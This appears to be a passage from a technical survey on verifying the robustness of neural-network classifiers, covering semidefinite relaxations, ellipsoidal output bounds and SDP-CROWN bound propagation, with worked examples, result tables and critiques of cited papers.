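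On a 64-core processor, the program listed the 39,835 pieces of an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and six layers of 50 units in 8.0 seconds. Two competing programs, RPM and Relucent, took 350 and 1,212 seconds. For a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units, it found 6,370,164 pieces in just under 16 minutes, while both competitors exceeded the one-hour limit. Yarbrough and colleagues ran all these measurements themselves, and their program was sometimes slower on networks with only a few hundred pieces.

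The networks in this comparison have at most eight inputs, whereas an image has hundreds or thousands. Even counting the pieces of a network with one hidden layer is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem. The method that Yarbrough and colleagues use to find the facets of a piece takes time that grows, in the worst case, like m^⌊p/2⌋ for m hyperplanes and p inputs, so the exponent is 4 for eight inputs and 392 for an MNIST digit. They expect linear programming to be the better choice as p increases, but that would reduce only the computation per piece, not the number of pieces.

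## How does an ellipsoid around the outputs prove that a prediction is stable?

Listing a network's linear pieces becomes impractical well before inputs are as large as images. Another approach handles all the pieces together by describing the network with quadratic inequalities that hold for every allowed input, whichever units are on. A semidefinite program (SDP) then finds an ellipsoid that contains all the outputs. If the whole ellipsoid lies on the predicted class's side of its boundary with every other class, the prediction is stable.

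### Writing the network as quadratic constraints

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, express the whole problem in quadratic constraints, which are inequalities or equations of degree at most two. An ellipsoid of inputs with centre q and shape matrix Q needs only one constraint,

1 − (x − q)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − q) ≥ 0.

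A box needs one quadratic inequality for each coordinate, (uⱼ − xⱼ)(xⱼ − lⱼ) ≥ 0, because this product is negative when xⱼ is outside the interval from lⱼ to uⱼ.

A ReLU unit with preactivation z and output y has the three constraints introduced earlier:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

They describe the unit exactly, so nothing has been lost at this stage.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas also add constraints on pairs of units. The slope of the ReLU between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1, so any units i and j satisfy (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≤ (yᵢ − yⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ), even if they belong to different layers. The exact description already implies this inequality, but adding it can still strengthen the relaxation. A network with 1,000 hidden units has almost half a million such pairs, and a user can leave some out to save time. The same approach works for sigmoid and tanh, whose slopes also lie between 0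 and 1, but the constraints then describe the function only approximately.

### Adding the constraints up

The S-procedure, a technique from control theory, turns the constraints into a proof by adding them up. To prove that some quadratic expression p is non-negative for every allowed input, look for weights such that

p = (weighted sum of the constraints) + remainder,

where the remainder is non-negative everywhere. The weights on inequalities must be non-negative, while the weights on equations can have either sign. For an allowed input every term on the right is then at least zero, so p is too.

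Let ξ be the vector that lists x, all the unit outputs y, and the number 1. The remainder is a quadratic expression ξᵀRξ, which is non-negative everywhere exactly when the matrix R has no negative eigenvalue. The entries of R depend linearly on the weights, so an SDP solver can search for weights that meet this condition.

One unit with z between −1 and 1 shows how this works. The input constraint is 1 − z² ≥ 0, and

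1 − y² = (1 − z²) + (z − y)² + 2y(z − y).

The last term is zero by the ReLU equation and the other two are non-negative, so |y| ≤ 1. The input constraint has weight 1, and the remainder is (z − y)², whose matrix has eigenvalues 2, 0 and 0.

The method can also do much better than crude bound propagation. In the example network g(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|/4, let y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(−x₁). When |x₁| ≤ 0.5, interval bounds allow both to equal 0.5 at once. But the identity

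½ − y₁ − y₂ = (¼ − x₁²) + 2(y₁ − x₁/2 − ¼)² + 2(y₂ + x₁/2 − ¼)² + 2y₁(x₁ − y₁) + 2y₂(−x₁ − y₂)

proves that y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.5, because its last two terms are zero and the rest are non-negative. The same identity works for x₂. Together they give a lowest margin of 0.375 on the box of half-width 0.5, which is exact, whereas the interval bounds gave −0.25.

### The smallest ellipsoid with a proof

In Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, the expression to be proved non-negative describes an ellipsoid that the program itself chooses. Take a network with one hidden layer, so that z = W₁x + b₁, y = ReLU(z) and f(x) = W₂y + b₂. Write the unknown ellipsoid as the set of scores v with ‖Av + d‖₂ ≤ 1, where A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. All outputs lie inside it if

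1 − ‖A(W₂y + b₂) + d‖₂² ≥ 0

for every allowed input. Let M be the matrix of the weighted sum of constraints, and let k be the vector with kᵀξ = 1. The expression A(W₂y + b₂) + d is linear in ξ, so it equals Fᵀξ for a matrix F whose entries depend linearly on A and d. The S-procedure then requires that

kkᵀ − FFᵀ − M

have no negative eigenvalue.

The product FFᵀ is a problem because it contains squares of the unknown entries of A, and an SDP allows only linear expressions. The Schur complement removes it. For ordinary numbers, m − f² ≥ 0 holds exactly when the 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries m and 1 and off-diagonal entry f has no negative eigenvalue. The same equivalence holds for blocks, so the condition above is the same as requiring that the larger matrix with rows

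(kkᵀ − M, F) and (Fᵀ, I)

have no negative eigenvalue. Every entry is now linear in the unknowns.

As in the general problem of enclosing a set, minimising the volume means minimising −log det A, which is a convex function of A. The program is therefore

minimise −log det A subject to the larger matrix having no negative eigenvalue.

The solver chooses A, d and the weights together to find the smallest ellipsoid for which these constraints provide a proof. This ellipsoid may be larger than the smallest one around the outputs.

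There are two ways to handle deeper networks. The first is to enclose each layer's output in an ellipsoid and use it as the input set of the next layer. This requires every ellipsoid to have positive volume, which Fazlyab and colleagues ensure by assuming that no layer is wider than the one before it and that the weight matrices have full rank. The second is to put the units of all layers into ξ and solve a single program. This keeps the relations between layers, but the matrix then has a row for every input and every unit. Fazlyab and colleagues demonstrate the output ellipsoid on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and at most 50 hidden units, so their results don't show how many image predictions the method can certify.

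### The relaxation gap in one unit

For the single unit with z between −1 and 1, the output range is [0, 1]. The program returns [−1, 1], which is twice as long, even though an ellipsoid in one dimension is an interval and could match the output range exactly.

To see why, suppose that the constraints prove that y lies within r of some centre m. Then there is an identity

r² − (y − m)² = (weighted sum of the constraints) + remainder,

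and, like any identity between polynomials, it holds for all values of z and y, including values that the unit can't produce. Evaluate both sides at z = y = 1 and at z = y = −1, and take the average. On the right, the input constraint 1 − z² is zero at both points, as are y − z and y(y − z). The constraint y ≥ 0 contributes 1 and −1 times its weight, which cancel. Only the remainder is left, and its average is non-negative. On the left the average is r² − 1 − m². So r² ≥ 1 + m², and no interval with r < 1 has a proof.

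The true range has r = m = ½ and fails this test. The point z = y = −1 violates y ≥ 0, but the relaxation applies that inequality only on average, and the average of 1 and −1 is 0. This difference between what is true and what can be proved with the relaxation is called the relaxation gap.

Extra constraints can close this gap. Interval bounds give 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, and Fazlyab and colleagues add such bounds to the program as quadratic constraints. Here the constraint is y(1 − y) ≥ 0, which describes exactly the desired interval. Bounds on the preactivations also help. If z is never negative, then y = z, so the inequality y ≥ z becomes an equation and the solver can also give it a negative weight. These bounds take little computation, but they can be loose in deep networks.

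### Testing the ellipsoid against the decision boundary

Once the solver has found A and d, the rest is a short calculation. The centre of the ellipsoid is q = −A⁻¹d and its shape matrix is Q = A⁻². If cᵀv is the margin of the predicted class over class j, its lowest value on the ellipsoid, cᵀq − √(cᵀQc), becomes

−cᵀA⁻¹d − ‖A⁻¹c‖₂.

The prediction is stable if this is positive for every wrong class.

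The ellipsoid with the smallest volume isn't necessarily the best one for this test. The test depends on the ellipsoid's width in the directions c, whereas the volume depends on all widths equally. An ellipse with semi-axes 2 and 0.4 has a smaller area than the unit circle but is twice as wide in one direction. If the nearest tie lies in that direction, the circle is preferable.

One can also apply the S-procedure directly to the margin against each wrong class, without an ellipsoid. Suppose a classifier has the margin y + 0.5, where y is the output of the single unit above. The true lowest margin is 0.5. The ellipsoid [−1, 1] gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the test fails, but the direct proof succeeds and needs only the constraint y ≥ 0.

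The direct test is never weaker than the ellipsoid test when both use the same constraints. If an ellipsoid lies on the safe side of the boundary where two classes tie, the S-procedure can derive the safe margin from the ellipsoid's inequality, because the S-procedure is exact for a single quadratic constraint. Substituting the proof of that inequality into this derivation gives a direct proof of the margin. However, the direct test requires solving one SDP for each wrong class, while a single ellipsoid can be used for all of them.

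An ellipsoid is more useful when the output set itself is needed. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) studies a physical system that a neural network controls in repeated steps. Its program encloses the states that the system can reach after one step, and that enclosure becomes the input set for the next step. A polytope can be tighter than an ellipsoid if the user chooses the directions of its sides well, but choosing them becomes very difficult in many dimensions, so the paper recommends ellipsoids in that case.

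### The Ellipsoid Model for equilibrium networks

*Semialgebraic Representation* applies the method to monotone equilibrium networks, in which a single hidden layer feeds back into itself. The hidden vector y solves

y = ReLU(Wy + Ux + u),

and the scores are Cy + c. A monotonicity condition on W guarantees that each input has exactly one solution. The feedback causes no difficulty for quadratic constraints, which relate each output only to its preactivation, and it makes no difference that y also appears in the preactivation. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* calls the resulting program for the smallest output ellipsoid the Ellipsoid Model.

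The paper also generalises the S-procedure by allowing the weights to be polynomials rather than just constants. The weight on an inequality can be any sum of squares of polynomials, since such a sum is never negative, and the weight on an equation can be any polynomial. The remainder must also be a sum of squares. Increasing the permitted degree gives a sequence of SDPs whose ellipsoids have smaller and smaller volumes. At the lowest order, the weights are constants and the method is the S-procedure described above.

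The next order is enough to close the gap for the single unit. The identity

y(1 − y) = (1 − y)² · y + ½y² · (1 − z²) + ½y²(1 − y)² + ½y(y + z) · y(z − y)

proves that y lies in [0, 1]. The constraint y ≥ 0 now has the weight (1 − y)² and the input constraint has the weight ½y². The third term is a square, and the last is zero.

For images, this order is too large to solve. The MNIST network in the experiments has 784 inputs and 87 hidden units, so even the lowest order needs a matrix with 872 rows. The next order needs a row for every product of up to two variables, or 380,628 rows, but the solver used in the experiments can handle fewer than 5,000. The experiments therefore use only the lowest order. The table shows how many of the first 100 test images each test certified, and on how many a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack failed.

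| Perturbation | Ellipsoid Model | Direct test of the margins | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂, up to 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| ℓ∞, up to 0.01 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| ℓ∞, up to 0.05 | 0 | 24 | 82 |
| ℓ∞, up to 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The network misclassifies the remaining image in the first two rows even without a perturbation. On a laptop, the ellipsoid took about 500 seconds per image, while the direct test took up to 1,350 because it solves as many as nine programs. The ellipsoid thus saves about two thirds of the time and certifies as many images as the direct test on the small ℓ₂ ball. For ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.05, the ellipsoid certifies no images, although at least 24 of the predictions are stable. The direct test also leaves 58 images undecided there, with neither a proof nor a successful attack.

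The ellipsoid certified the image of a 7 at 0.1 in the ℓ₂ norm but not in the ℓ∞ norm. A tighter enclosure wouldn't have helped, because the prediction is unstable within the ℓ∞ limit. The attack found inputs there that score higher as a 3 than as a 7.

The network is robust if the ellipsoid lies on the safe side of every tie. The paper writes "if and only if", but the converse is false because the ellipsoid can cross a tie at a point that no input reaches. In the paper's own results for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.01, the direct test proved the stability of at least seven predictions that had failed the ellipsoid test.

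### When is the relaxation exact?

For some networks, an SDP relaxation has no gap. The relaxation can be seen as replacing every number with a vector. A fixed unit vector e replaces the number 1, inner products replace products, and a variable's value is the component of its vector along e. If all the vectors in an optimal solution are parallel to e, they behave like ordinary numbers and the bound is exact. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) applies this criterion to the program of Fazlyab and colleagues when the task is to find linear bounds on the outputs, as in the direct test. The criterion comes from earlier work by Zhang, who used it to find a condition for exactness in networks with one hidden layer.

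They show that the bounds are exact for a single unit if the midpoint of its preactivation interval is not negative. The unit with z between −1 and 1 meets this condition, and the constraints prove both y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1. This is consistent with the gap above, which arises only when a single ellipsoid has to provide both bounds.

If the midpoint is negative, the bound can be slightly too high. For z between −1 and 0.2, the largest output is 0.2, but the relaxation allows 0.225. Azuma and colleagues extend the one-unit result to boxes of inputs when the weight matrix is diagonal, so that each unit depends on only one input. Hidden layers in practice mix their inputs, so the extension covers few real networks.

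Their result for ellipsoidal inputs would matter much more. They claim that the relaxation is exact for any network with one hidden layer when the inputs fill a Euclidean ball, subject to some technical conditions on the SDP. But a network with three hidden units is a counterexample. Let the inputs fill the unit disc, set all biases to zero, and let the three weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. The largest possible value of y₁ + y₂ + y₃ is 1, attained when x equals one of the weight vectors.

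In the relaxation, x₁ and x₂ become vectors. They can be perpendicular to each other and to e, each with length 1/√2, which satisfies the input constraint. Every preactivation zᵢ then also has length 1/√2 and is perpendicular to e. The relaxed equation yᵢ · (yᵢ − zᵢ) = 0 places yᵢ on the sphere that has the segment from 0 to zᵢ as a diameter, so yᵢ can have a component of 1/(2√2) along e. The three components add up to about 1.06, more than the true maximum of 1. Adding the pairwise slope constraints doesn't exclude this solution.

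The error in the proof seems to be in the step that replaces the vectors by their components along e. That step holds certain coefficients fixed, although they change with the vectors. Exactness for ellipsoidal inputs therefore can't be taken as established, even for one hidden layer. The gap in the counterexample is only 6 per cent, but a classifier with the margin 1.03 − y₁ − y₂ − y₃ would be stable on the whole disc, and these constraints could not prove it.

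### Random inputs and confidence ellipsoids

The proof so far covers every perturbation in a bounded set, but sensor noise may be unbounded. For this case, Fazlyab and colleagues choose an ellipsoid that contains the random input with probability at least p, called a confidence ellipsoid, and pass it through the same SDP. If every output from this ellipsoid is safe, the network's output is safe with probability at least p, but the result no longer guarantees stability for every possible input.

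For an n-dimensional input with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the ellipsoid has the form

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ k.

If the input is Gaussian, k is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives k = n/(1 − p). At 95 per cent confidence, dropping the Gaussian assumption raises k from about 6 to 40 for two inputs, and from about 850 to 15,680 for the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit. In the MNIST case, this makes every semi-axis more than four times as long.

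Suppose the example network g receives inputs with mean zero and independent coordinates whose standard deviations are 0.3 and 1.5. The largest safe ellipse with axes proportional to these standard deviations has k = 4.34. If the inputs are Gaussian, the ellipse contains about 89 per cent of them, while the true probability that the prediction is unchanged is about 93 per cent. The difference comes from safe inputs outside the ellipse, which the certificate does not count. If only the mean and covariance are known, the guarantee from the same ellipse falls to 54 per cent.

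A confidence ellipsoid limits how often an input falls outside it, but not how far. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) addresses this with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. Worst-case CVaR is the highest such average among all distributions with the given mean and covariance. The input constraint then has to hold for this worst-case average instead of with certainty. The ReLU constraints still hold with certainty, so the matrix inequality stays the same. Its solution guarantees that the output condition also holds on average over the worst fraction ε.

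Kishida proves that this produces the same input ellipsoid as before when Σ fixes the ellipsoid's shape. The quantity (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is never negative and has mean n, so its average over the worst fraction ε can't exceed n/ε, which is Chebyshev's value of k when ε = 1 − p. The smallest output ellipsoids are therefore the same too. The new version gives a stronger guarantee for the same ellipsoid because it also limits the average size of the violations. It can also handle other input sets, such as polytopes.

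The paper's classification experiment does not confirm the guarantee. Kishida trained a network with 32 hidden units on 8 × 8 images of digits, set ε to 0.2, and generated inputs from six distributions with the mean and covariance of the images of a 6. For five of them, the margin over the highest-scoring wrong class, averaged over the worst 20 per cent of inputs, was between 3.8 and 6.5. For Student's t-distribution, which produces more extreme values, it was −0.092, and about 6 per cent of the inputs were misclassified. A guarantee for each wrong class separately would not strictly rule out this result, because the experiment compares the correct class with whichever wrong class scores highest. The printed condition also appears to have its sign reversed, as it requires the correct class to score below the others in the tail. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method certifies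 this classifier.

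## How can ellipsoids be propagated through large networks?

The SDP that encloses a network's outputs in one ellipsoid needs a matrix with a row for every input and every unit, which rules out large networks. Bound propagation handles much larger ones because it treats one layer at a time, but it encloses the preactivations in boxes, which fit Euclidean perturbations badly. SDP-CROWN combines the two approaches by propagating linear bounds layer by layer and using a ball or an ellipsoid at each layer to tighten them. It certified 63.5 per cent of the test images on the CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons.

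### Why SDP solvers stall at about ten thousand neurons

A dense SDP relaxation of n neurons has a matrix variable with n² entries, and its solving time grows roughly with n³. In double precision, the matrix takes up 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 neurons and 34 gigabytes for the 65,546 neurons of the largest network that Chiu and colleagues certified. The larger matrix would not fit in the memory of the graphics card they used. Running time is an even tighter limit. BM-Full, one of the SDP methods they tested, needed 0.3 hours per image on a network with 994 neurons. If its running time grows with n³, it would need almost ten years per image on the largest network.

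Depth adds to the difficulty because an SDP relaxation of a deep network is tight only if the solver starts with good bounds on every preactivation. Computing those bounds with SDPs too would mean solving thousands of programs before the main one, so in practice practitioners use a faster but looser method.

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) reduced the memory requirement with a solver that works on the dual problem. The solver finds the eigenvectors it needs by repeated forward and backward passes through the network, so memory grows only linearly with the number of activations. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it raised verified accuracy (the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies) from 1 to 88 per cent on an MNIST network and from 6 to 40 per cent on a CIFAR-10 network. Neither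 network had special training for verification. The limit of about 10,000 neurons that Chiu and colleagues give already takes such solvers into account.

### Linear bounds in three steps

Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with a straight line above or below it. This turns the margin into a linear function of the input, whose minimum over a ball or ellipsoid has a simple formula. α-CROWN, a version of this method, also optimises the lines.

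Suppose that for every vector c, a function φ gives a lower bound φ(c) on cᵀx over the outputs x of the previous layer. At the input, the bound is exact because φ(c) = cᵀq − √(cᵀQc) is the minimum of cᵀx over the input ellipsoid. In three steps, α-CROWN extends the bound through the next layer, which computes z = Wx + b and then applies the ReLU.

It begins with a forward step that applies φ to each row of W and to the row's negative, which gives an interval from lᵢ to uᵢ for every preactivation zᵢ.

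Next come the lines. If the interval contains no negative numbers, the unit's output is zᵢ, and if it contains no positive numbers, the output is 0. A unit whose interval contains both is called unstable, and for it

αᵢzᵢ ≤ ReLU(zᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(zᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where αᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1. To bound cᵀReLU(z) from below, α-CROWN uses the lower line where cᵢ is positive and the upper line where it is negative. Adding up the lines gives a bound sᵀz + t with a vector of slopes s and an offset t.

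The backward step substitutes Wx + b for z. The bound becomes a linear function of x with coefficients Wᵀs, to which φ applies again:

new bound = φ(Wᵀs) + bᵀs + t.

Every choice of the αᵢ gives a valid bound. The program can therefore improve them by gradient ascent and stop at any time.

In the example network g(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|/4, crude interval bounds gave a lower bound of −0.25 on the box of half-width 0.5. Linear bounds are tighter. Each preactivation z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 1/4. Adding the lines for ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) cancels x₁ and leaves 0.5. The same happens with x₂, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, which is exact.

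α-CROWN loses this accuracy on a disc of radius r. The preactivations have the same intervals as on the box of half-width r, so the bound is 1 − 1.25r, although the lowest margin on the disc is about 1 − 1.03r. The method therefore certifies discs only up to radius 0.8, while the largest safe disc has radius 0.970. The backward step uses the disc instead of the box, but this doesn't tighten the bound here because the slopes cancel and leave no linear term.

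The loss grows with the dimension n, because the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. α-CROWN's lines have to be valid at those corners, even though no allowed input lies there, so the resulting bound can be as loose as if the ball's radius were up to √n times larger.

### One extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes s from α-CROWN and recomputes the offset t, so that the bound has to hold only on a ball that contains the preactivations. If the ball has centre q and radius ρ, the best offset is the lowest value of cᵀReLU(z) − sᵀz on it. For any λ > 0, this value is at least the minimum over all z of

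cᵀReLU(z) − sᵀz + (λ/2)(‖z − q‖₂² − ρ²),

because the added term is never positive inside the ball. This is the S-procedure with a single weight.

The new expression is a sum of terms that each contain only one zᵢ, so each can be minimised separately. For zᵢ ≥ 0 the term is (λ/2)zᵢ² + (cᵢ − sᵢ − λqᵢ)zᵢ plus a constant. For zᵢ ≤ 0 it is a similar quadratic in −zᵢ with the linear coefficient sᵢ + λqᵢ. A quadratic (λ/2)y² + py with y ≥ 0 has the minimum −min(p, 0)²/(2λ). Taking the lower of the two minima for each unit and adding them up gives

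t = −½ [ λ(ρ² − ‖q‖₂²) + ‖p‖₂²/λ ], where pᵢ = min(cᵢ − sᵢ − λqᵢ, sᵢ + λqᵢ, 0).

Chiu and colleagues obtain the same formula from the dual of an SDP relaxation. The usual SDP has n² unknowns for a layer of n units, while this one leaves only λ, which gradient ascent can optimise together with the αᵢ.

If the ball is centred at zero, the best λ gives t = −ρ‖p‖₂. The corresponding offset in α-CROWN is −ρ‖p‖₁, which is up to √n times as large in magnitude and reaches that factor when all the pᵢ are equal. Chiu and colleagues prove that no better offset exists for a single layer with a ball centred at zero. For other centres they have no such proof and rely on experiments.

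In the example, when the input lies in the disc of radius r, the four preactivations x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ form a vector of length at most √2 · r. The slopes are −1/2, −1/2, −1/8 and −1/8, and p has the same entries, so ‖p‖₂ = √(17/32). The offset is −√2 · r · √(17/32) = −(√17/4)r, and the linear terms cancel as before. SDP-CROWN's lower bound is therefore 1 − (√17/4)r. This equals the true lowest margin, so SDP-CROWN certifies every disc of radius below 4/√17.

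### Carrying the ellipsoid forward

Deeper layers need a ball around their own preactivations. A ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart, and a matrix W stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, ‖W‖₂. The radius at each layer is therefore at most the input radius times the spectral norms of all the matrices up to that layer. The centre must be the network's actual preactivation at the original input. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies the weight matrices and leaves out the ReLUs, which gives the wrong centre if units with a negative preactivation feed into later layers.)

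A ball is a poor fit if W stretches some directions much more than others. Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with the matrix

W = [[0.5, 0.5], [1.5, −0.5]]

applied to the unit disc. The image is a tilted ellipse whose semi-axes, 1.618 and 0.618, are the singular values of W. The smallest enclosing disc has radius 1.618. The enclosing box has half-widths equal to the lengths of the rows of W, which are 0.707 and 1.581.

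To find an axis-aligned ellipse, the method divides each coordinate by its half-width, so the box becomes a square of half-width 1. The smallest circle around the rescaled image has radius 1.203. Undoing the rescaling turns this circle into an ellipse with semi-axes 1.203 · 0.707 = 0.851 and 1.203 · 1.581 = 1.902.

| Set in the plane of preactivations | Area |
|---|---|
| Exact image of the disc | 3.14 |
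| Intersection of box and axis-aligned ellipse | 4.26 |
| Box | 4.47 |
| Axis-aligned ellipse | 5.08 |
| Enclosing disc | 8.22 |

The caption of the paper's illustration gives the disc a radius of 1.530 and the ellipse semi-axes of 0.546 and 1.936. These values contradict the paper's formulas and can't be right, since the image reaches 0.707 in the first coordinate and an ellipse with a semi-axis of 0.546 would not contain it.

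The axis-aligned ellipse is larger than the box and extends past its sides, but it leaves out the box's four corners. Both contain the exact image, so their intersection does too, and SDP-CROWN can use the intersection by adding one multiplier per unit. Cutting off the corners removes only 5 per cent of the box in two dimensions, but an n-dimensional box has 2ⁿ corners, and these distant points make α-CROWN loose.

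Keeping the tilted ellipse would avoid this loss, but the outputs of the next ReLU may not fit in an ellipse of the same shape and size. They always fit when the ellipsoid is axis-aligned, because a ReLU never increases the difference between a point's coordinate and the centre's. Suppose the biases keep the first unit off and the second on throughout the tilted ellipse. The outputs then vary only in the second coordinate, by up to 1.581 in either direction, but the ellipse extends only 1.414 from its centre along that axis, so some outputs would fall outside it.

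### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on the first 200 test images, using networks they had trained with a penalty on the spectral norms. The table gives verified accuracies and average times per image on a single V100 graphics card. The attack limit is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and on which PGD attacks failed, so no verifier can exceed it. The Lipschitz column gives the accuracy that can be verified using only the product of the layers' spectral norms.

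| Network | Neurons | ℓ₂ radius | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 0% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% (12 s) | 7.5% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% | 33% |
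| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% (10 s) | 24.5% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 7,934 | 24/255 | 52.5% | 43.5% (9 s) | 6% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 9,838 | 24/255 | 50.5% | 46% (25 s) | 22.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% | 47.5% |

SDP-CROWN certifies far more than α-CROWN, but α-CROWN is a weak baseline here. Multiplying the spectral norms takes about a second or less and already certifies most of what SDP-CROWN does. SDP-CROWN adds 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the MNIST networks and 6 to 16.5 on the CIFAR-10 networks. Much of the verified accuracy therefore comes from how the networks were trained.

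On the fully connected network, slower verifiers did better than SDP-CROWN. Three of them extend α-CROWN with branch-and-bound, which splits the problem according to whether unstable units are on or off. These certified 36 to 41 per cent in about three to five minutes per image, and BM-Full certified 53 per cent. This network was the only one small enough for BM-Full, and its results give little support to the paper's claim that SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of full SDP methods.

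Training with the Lipschitz penalty also reduces ordinary accuracy. ConvSmall classifies 87.5 per cent of MNIST images correctly when trained with the penalty and 98.5 per cent when trained without it. For CNN-A on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 62 per cent with the penalty and 80.5 per cent without it.

### Geometric loss and functional loss

Without the penalty, the product of the spectral norms can exceed 1,000, and the propagated balls become too large to be useful. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends SDP-CROWN to such networks and distinguishes two reasons why a linear bound can be too low.

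Geometric loss arises when the enclosure contains preactivations that no allowed input produces. In α-CROWN, this loss comes from the box's corners. The axis-aligned ellipsoid reduces the loss but is still too wide in directions where the true image is narrow. In the example with the matrix W, after each coordinate is divided by its half-width, the ellipse is 1.62 times as wide as the image in the narrowest direction. This ratio is the condition number of the rescaled matrix, which can be arbitrarily large.

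Functional loss is the loss that remains even if the enclosure is perfect, because the verifier searches only some of the possible linear bounds. α-CROWN has no functional loss on its box, because its best line always reaches the true minimum there. SDP-CROWN uses α-CROWN's slopes, which were chosen for the box and can be wrong for the ellipsoid.

Suppose, for instance, that two preactivations fill the disc of radius 1 around (−0.5, −0.5) and we want a lower bound on −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The true minimum is −0.5, at (0.5, −0.5). Each preactivation ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so α-CROWN's upper line for each ReLU has slope 1/4. A bound with this slope must hold at (−1.21, −1.21), where both ReLUs output zero, so its offset can be at most −0.60. Its lowest value on the disc is then −0.71, at (0.21, 0.21). A slope of zero would have given the exact minimum of −0.5.

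Affine-image SDP-CROWN removes this restriction and optimises the slopes freely along with the other parameters. It also reduces the geometric loss by keeping the image {Wx + b} of the previous layer's ellipsoid as an additional constraint, alongside the box and the axis-aligned ellipsoid. If the input set is an ellipsoid, its image is exactly the set of first-layer preactivations, so the enclosure there has no geometric loss. At later layers, any error comes from the ellipsoid that encloses the previous layer's outputs, because the image of that ellipsoid is exact.

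### A cheap substitute for the matrix condition

The affine image makes the offset harder to compute. Write the previous layer's outputs as a centre plus Du, where D is the diagonal matrix of semi-axes and ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1. The preactivations are then z = q + WDu. Every unit now has its own multiplier λᵢ instead of sharing one with the whole layer. Adding ½ Σ λᵢ(zᵢ − qᵢ)² to the expression again separates it into one-variable problems, but the same amount has to come off afterwards. In terms of u it equals ½uᵀMu, where

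M = D Wᵀ Λ W D,

and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ. If σI − M has no negative eigenvalue, this amount is at most σ/2, and the offset is

t = −½ [ σ + Σ (pᵢ²/λᵢ − λᵢqᵢ²) ].

The full theorem has further terms for the box and the axis-aligned ellipsoid.

The best σ is the largest eigenvalue of M. But M has a row for every input of the layer (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), so requiring σI − M to have no negative eigenvalue would bring back the large dense SDP. The original SDP-CROWN in effect sets σ to ‖WD‖₂² times the largest λᵢ. This equals the largest eigenvalue of M when all the λᵢ are the same, but can be much higher when they differ.

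The new method uses scaled diagonal dominance. By Gershgorin's theorem, no eigenvalue of M exceeds the largest row sum, counting each diagonal entry as it is and the other entries by their absolute values. Multiplying column j by a positive number lⱼ and dividing row j by the same number changes the row sums but leaves the eigenvalues alone. So for any positive l₁, …, lₙ, a valid choice is

σ = max over i of ( Mᵢᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ| ),

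or zero if that is larger. The solver optimises the scaling numbers together with the slopes and multipliers.

For the matrix W above, with D = I and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, M is [[2.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]] and its largest eigenvalue is 2.618. Without scaling, the larger row sum is 3. Choosing l₂/l₁ = 0.236 makes both row sums 2.618, which matches the largest eigenvalue. As λ₂ shrinks towards zero, the largest eigenvalue and the larger row sum both fall to 0.5, while the original SDP-CROWN's value stays at 2.618. In larger matrices, the row sums can remain too high even with the best scaling, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative entries from cancelling.

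Convolutional layers suit this condition well. Each unit reads a small window of the image, so an entry of M can be nonzero only if its two pixels share a window. With 4 × 4 windows, a pixel of an MNIST digit shares a window with at most 49 of the 784 pixels, including itself. The program computes only these entries, on a graphics card, and never forms the dense matrix.

### Gains without Lipschitz regularisation

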